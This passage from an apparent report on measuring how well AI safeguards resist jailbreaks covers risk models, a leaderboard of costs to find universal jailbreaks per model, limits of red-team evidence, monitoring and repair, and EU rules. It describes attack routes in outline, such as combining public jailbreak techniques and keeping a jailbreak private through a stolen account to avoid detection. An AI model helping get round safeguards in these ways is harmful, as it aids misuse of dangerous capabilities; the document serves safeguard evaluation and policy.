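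For example, a novice with an unguarded model might have a 10% chance of success after 60 days and 180 requests. If the red team needed 40 days to get 180 requests answered, a novice would reach the same 10% only after 100 days. The developer then estimates how many novices would persist that long and uses this to calculate the average chance of success. Multiplying that average by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success gives the total risk. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI system gives the risk the system adds.

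The 40-day figure for the delay comes from the red team, and it can change a lot if the team differs even slightly from real attackers. If a real novice could buy a working jailbreak in an afternoon, the delay would almost disappear. Clymer and colleagues let their red team shop for jailbreaks too, but this helps only if the testers find the same sellers a real novice would.

Other numbers in the calculation, such as how many people attempt an attack and how long they persist, come from expert estimates rather than red teaming, and there are hardly any real cases to check those estimates against. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them cautious. I think developers can do this for some assumptions, for example by letting testers start with the easiest requests.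 It's harder to be cautious about the number of attempts, because news of a working jailbreak might encourage people to try.

If the red team never gets an answer, this method has no trend to extend, and the developer knows only that the first success takes more time than the testers spent.

The UK AI Security Institute's guidance on safeguard evaluation is less mathematical. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then justify their decision. It recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence, and considers it useful to publish the justification, with parts removed if necessary. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method of Clymer and colleagues as one way to connect such evidence to a release decision. Some of the institute's staff helped write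 the method, so its support isn't an independent endorsement.

### Robustness as a price

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports what it would cost to break each model, without estimating the harm. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of public jailbreak techniques and another 500 that one experienced red teamer put together. They used harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half.

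| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The large gap between models is convincing. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who needs one jailbreak and wants to be sure it's reliable. Leaving out biology, this raised the figures to $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area, but the ranking stayed the same. F5 Labs (2026) also found a wide spread on its own security index, from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

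The low and high prices rest on different kinds of evidence. The $58 comes from jailbreaks that worked, so it shows that someone with FAR.AI's tools can break Grok 4.5 cheaply. The $14,000 comes from a search that found no working jailbreak. If none of $n$ combinations works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in $n$ would, so an attacker who draws from the same pool should expect to try at least $n/3$ of them. Timm and colleagues convert that number of tries into a dollar cost.

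The $14,000 is therefore a minimum price for one way of searching, and an attacker who searched another way could spend less. The UK AI Security Institute's testers often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking in GPT-5.6. Even at several hundred dollars an hour, a few hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,000. Those testers had unusual access, though, so a criminal might well have paid more.

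Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones, but some of this apparent strength may come from the automated judge's errors. The judge missed about a third of the real successes in biology when Timm and colleagues compared it with human reviewers. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be perfectly even, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass on the older Grok 4.3.

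FAR.AI is fairly open about the limits. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". It is less careful about the weakest, suggesting that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. But the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model, even with the expert's combinations.

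### Three ways to word the claim

No amount of testing can support a developer's claim that no jailbreak exists, even if every simulated attack fails. The claim covers every attack that anyone could ever invent, and one success would disprove it.

It's much easier to defend the claim that testers found no jailbreaks in a certain number of hours than the claim that none exist, but even 1,000 hours without a find is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a red team works for that long, about the length of the Fable 5 bounty, and finds nothing. At 95% confidence, that rules out a rate above roughly 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people each spent an hour on the model after its release, they could still find as many as 30 jailbreaks without exceeding that rate. The real number should be lower, because most of those people would be less skilled than the testers.

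The number of hours spent on testing is also hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester from the UK AI Security Institute says the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse. This figure is easier to use than hours spent on failed attacks because it gives a rough upper limit on how long a similar team would need.

The claim that breaking a system costs at least a certain amount is the most useful of the three, since anyone can compare that amount with what an attacker is likely to spend, but it's harder to prove than it looks. A successful attack shows that breaking the system costs at most what the attacker spent. If the attack fails, we learn only that this attacker would have had to spend more using the same methods. To establish a minimum, the developer also needs to argue that no cheaper method exists. That minimum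 applies only until somebody posts a working jailbreak.

A good claim would describe the attackers and show that they could have succeeded. For example, a developer might write that five separate teams each spent 200 hours on the released version and found no universal jailbreak for biology, and that four of the five broke a copy with one safeguard removed. Readers could then make a reasonable guess at $q_1$, which they couldn't do from the number of hours alone, however large. The developer would still need to list what the teams didn't try.

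### When somebody gets through

If a developer can't show that no jailbreak exists, it can try to show that a jailbreak won't stay useful for long. With monitoring and fast repair, a system can be acceptably safe even if attackers sometimes get past the safeguards, provided the developer fixes the jailbreak before attackers can use it to cause harm.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because a novice needs a long time to finish a dangerous project. A developer that responds within one month, by restricting access to the model if necessary, would therefore act in time. The three-month figure depends on example numbers that Clymer and colleagues chose, so a real developer would have to estimate its own.

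This argument works much better for biological weapons than for hacking, because someone who needs months of advice will probably lose access partway through, while someone who needs a single exploit may have it before anyone notices. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. Repair can't undo answers the model has already given or fix copies that people have downloaded.

The argument can fail even for slow harms if the developer is slow to detect jailbreaks. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every 100 days. If the developer takes 10 days to notice and fix each one, attackers have a working jailbreak about 10% of the time. If it takes 60 days, they have a working jailbreak more than half the time. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it through a stolen account could easily go unnoticed for that long. Anthropic learned about the Bangui propaganda operation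 only from an outside tip.

Developers should therefore test detection and repair as well. An unannounced attack on the live service, like the ones European banks commission, would show how many days pass before somebody reacts. To test repairs, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak testers find and giving each variation to a different tester. This would show whether a fix stops the underlying method or just one version of it.

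### What the rules require

The European Union has gone furthest towards making such tests compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale misuse. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. CSET describes the code as voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

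Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists red teaming, adversarial testing and simulations among the methods the code highlights. Developers must make their evaluations reproducible and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Developers therefore aren't supposed to stop assessing their safeguards because no simulated attack succeeded before release.

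METR (2025) wrote an example of a company safety framework and marked which parts come from the code. The framework requires external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test, which is close to fidelity. It also requires safety margins and open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, which should reduce the coverage gap. These requirements are sensible, but a developer still has to judge how much evidence one test with no successful attacks provides.

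According to Kaur, METR's evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute's programme and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have a similar weakness. They deal more directly with whether a model resists attacks beyond the exact prompts in a test than with whether the test is large enough or resembles real use. Kaur wants developers to publish the number of independent trials, the success rates against weak and strong systems, and the strongest claim that the result supports.

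The EU code also requires independent outside evaluators. The online wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator and for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar benchmark scores help a model qualify as similarly safe. The second exception seems risky for safeguards against misuse, because closely related models can differ a lot, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 seemed to in Franco's tests.

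The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, explains that the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order changes and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw the model. The office prefers to begin with technical discussions, where it could ask how often the developer's red team succeeds against a deliberately weakened version of the model, because a developer that doesn't know this can't tell how much its red team's failure to break the real model proves.
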